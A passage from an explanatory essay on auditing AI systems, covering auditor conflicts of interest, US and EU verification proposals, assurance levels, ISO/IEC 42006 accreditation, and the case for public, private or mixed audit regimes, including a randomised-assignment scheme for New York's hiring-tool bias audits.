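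Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, acknowledges this kind of interest fairly openly. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from being undercut by competitors. The objection is still sound. Even New York's law, despite its gaps, excludes an auditor who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

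Congress could require such audits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a section on independent verification for frontier AI. Other proposals would have a federal regulator evaluate the most capable models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none had become law by early December.

The EU already has binding rules for such models, but they also rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, says the EU should be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and how its model performed in evaluations. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also want the Commission to use its full powers after the recent security incidents,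 including fines and removing a model from the market. Verification would make these powers more useful, because the Commission can hardly punish a company for a false evaluation result it cannot detect.

### How far can anyone rely on the auditor?

In New York, in the EU's platform audits and under the White House accord, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who gives a negative opinion may lose next year's contract. The company might also shop around for an auditor with a lenient method, and nobody outside would know. Rules against other financial ties don't remove the auditor's incentive to be lenient, because it comes from the audit fee itself.

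Accreditation can help establish whether an auditor is competent. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against this standard, and the certifier then checks a company's procedures against another, ISO/IEC 42001. If the tool company obtained such a certificate, the employer would have some evidence that the company manages risks in an orderly way, but the certificate wouldn't show whether its tool treats women fairly. New York's law doesn't require accreditation, only that the auditor be capable of objective and impartial judgement and have none of the prohibited ties.

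A reader also needs to know how much certainty the auditor claims. Accountants distinguish two levels.

| Level | What the auditor concludes | How it might sound for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The evidence supports a positive opinion, with a high but not absolute level of certainty | "In our opinion, the company kept its logs for six months" |
| Limited assurance | A smaller amount of work revealed no problem | "We found nothing to suggest that the company deleted its logs early" |

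The EU's platform audits must provide reasonable assurance. New York's law doesn't specify a level of assurance, and a bias audit there is closer to a set of calculations than to an audit opinion. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that the arithmetic is correct without claiming that the employer supplied all its data.

Accountants have begun to combine their methods with technical tests. Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It pairs an established type of report on a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. This seems better suited than a yearly audit to a system that changes often. The certificate would still depend on which agents and tests the auditor included.

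### Private auditors, public auditors or both?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing audit regimes by who develops the test, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Eight are American, including those for aircraft, medical software and companies' annual accounts, and the ninth is the EU's regime for online platforms. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

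Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where a failure could seriously harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the auditor sees sensitive information, compliance is expensive to verify or a few companies dominate the market. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of the most capable AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could audit governance and security and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs.

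The study describes how regimes work but doesn't measure how effective they are. Stein and colleagues instead assume that a regime is effective if its auditors suit the conditions in its industry. The recommendation is plausible, but nine cases can't show that an aviation-style regime would make AI safer.

The best argument for private auditors is that there are too many systems for officials to check. Thousands of employers might use hiring tools, for example. A firm that audits these tools every week will also develop skills that a small city department lacks, and private firms can specialise and hire quickly. Their weakness is that their income comes from the companies they audit.

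Public auditors don't need companies to rehire them, and a company may be more willing to show a secret model to an official than to a firm that also works for its competitors. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States could need hundreds of employees for this work. Public status also doesn't guarantee a good review. The department that found one problem among New York's 32 companies and the office that found 17 are both public bodies, and their results differed because of their methods and effort.

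A mixed system could keep private auditors but change who chooses them. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of firms, with each audit assigned to a firm that has the right expertise. They also cite research on auditor independence by Duflo and colleagues, who ran an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

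The same arrangement could work for bias audits, although fairness is harder to remeasure than pollution. The city could collect a fee from each employer, assign the auditor and repeat a random 10% of the audits. If an auditor falsified 20 audits in a year, the city would have an 88% chance of repeating at least one. The chance would be only 10% for a single false audit, so the penalty would have to be high enough to deter that too. The city would also need the original applicant data to repeat an audit, but Local Law 144 requires employers to publish only a summary.
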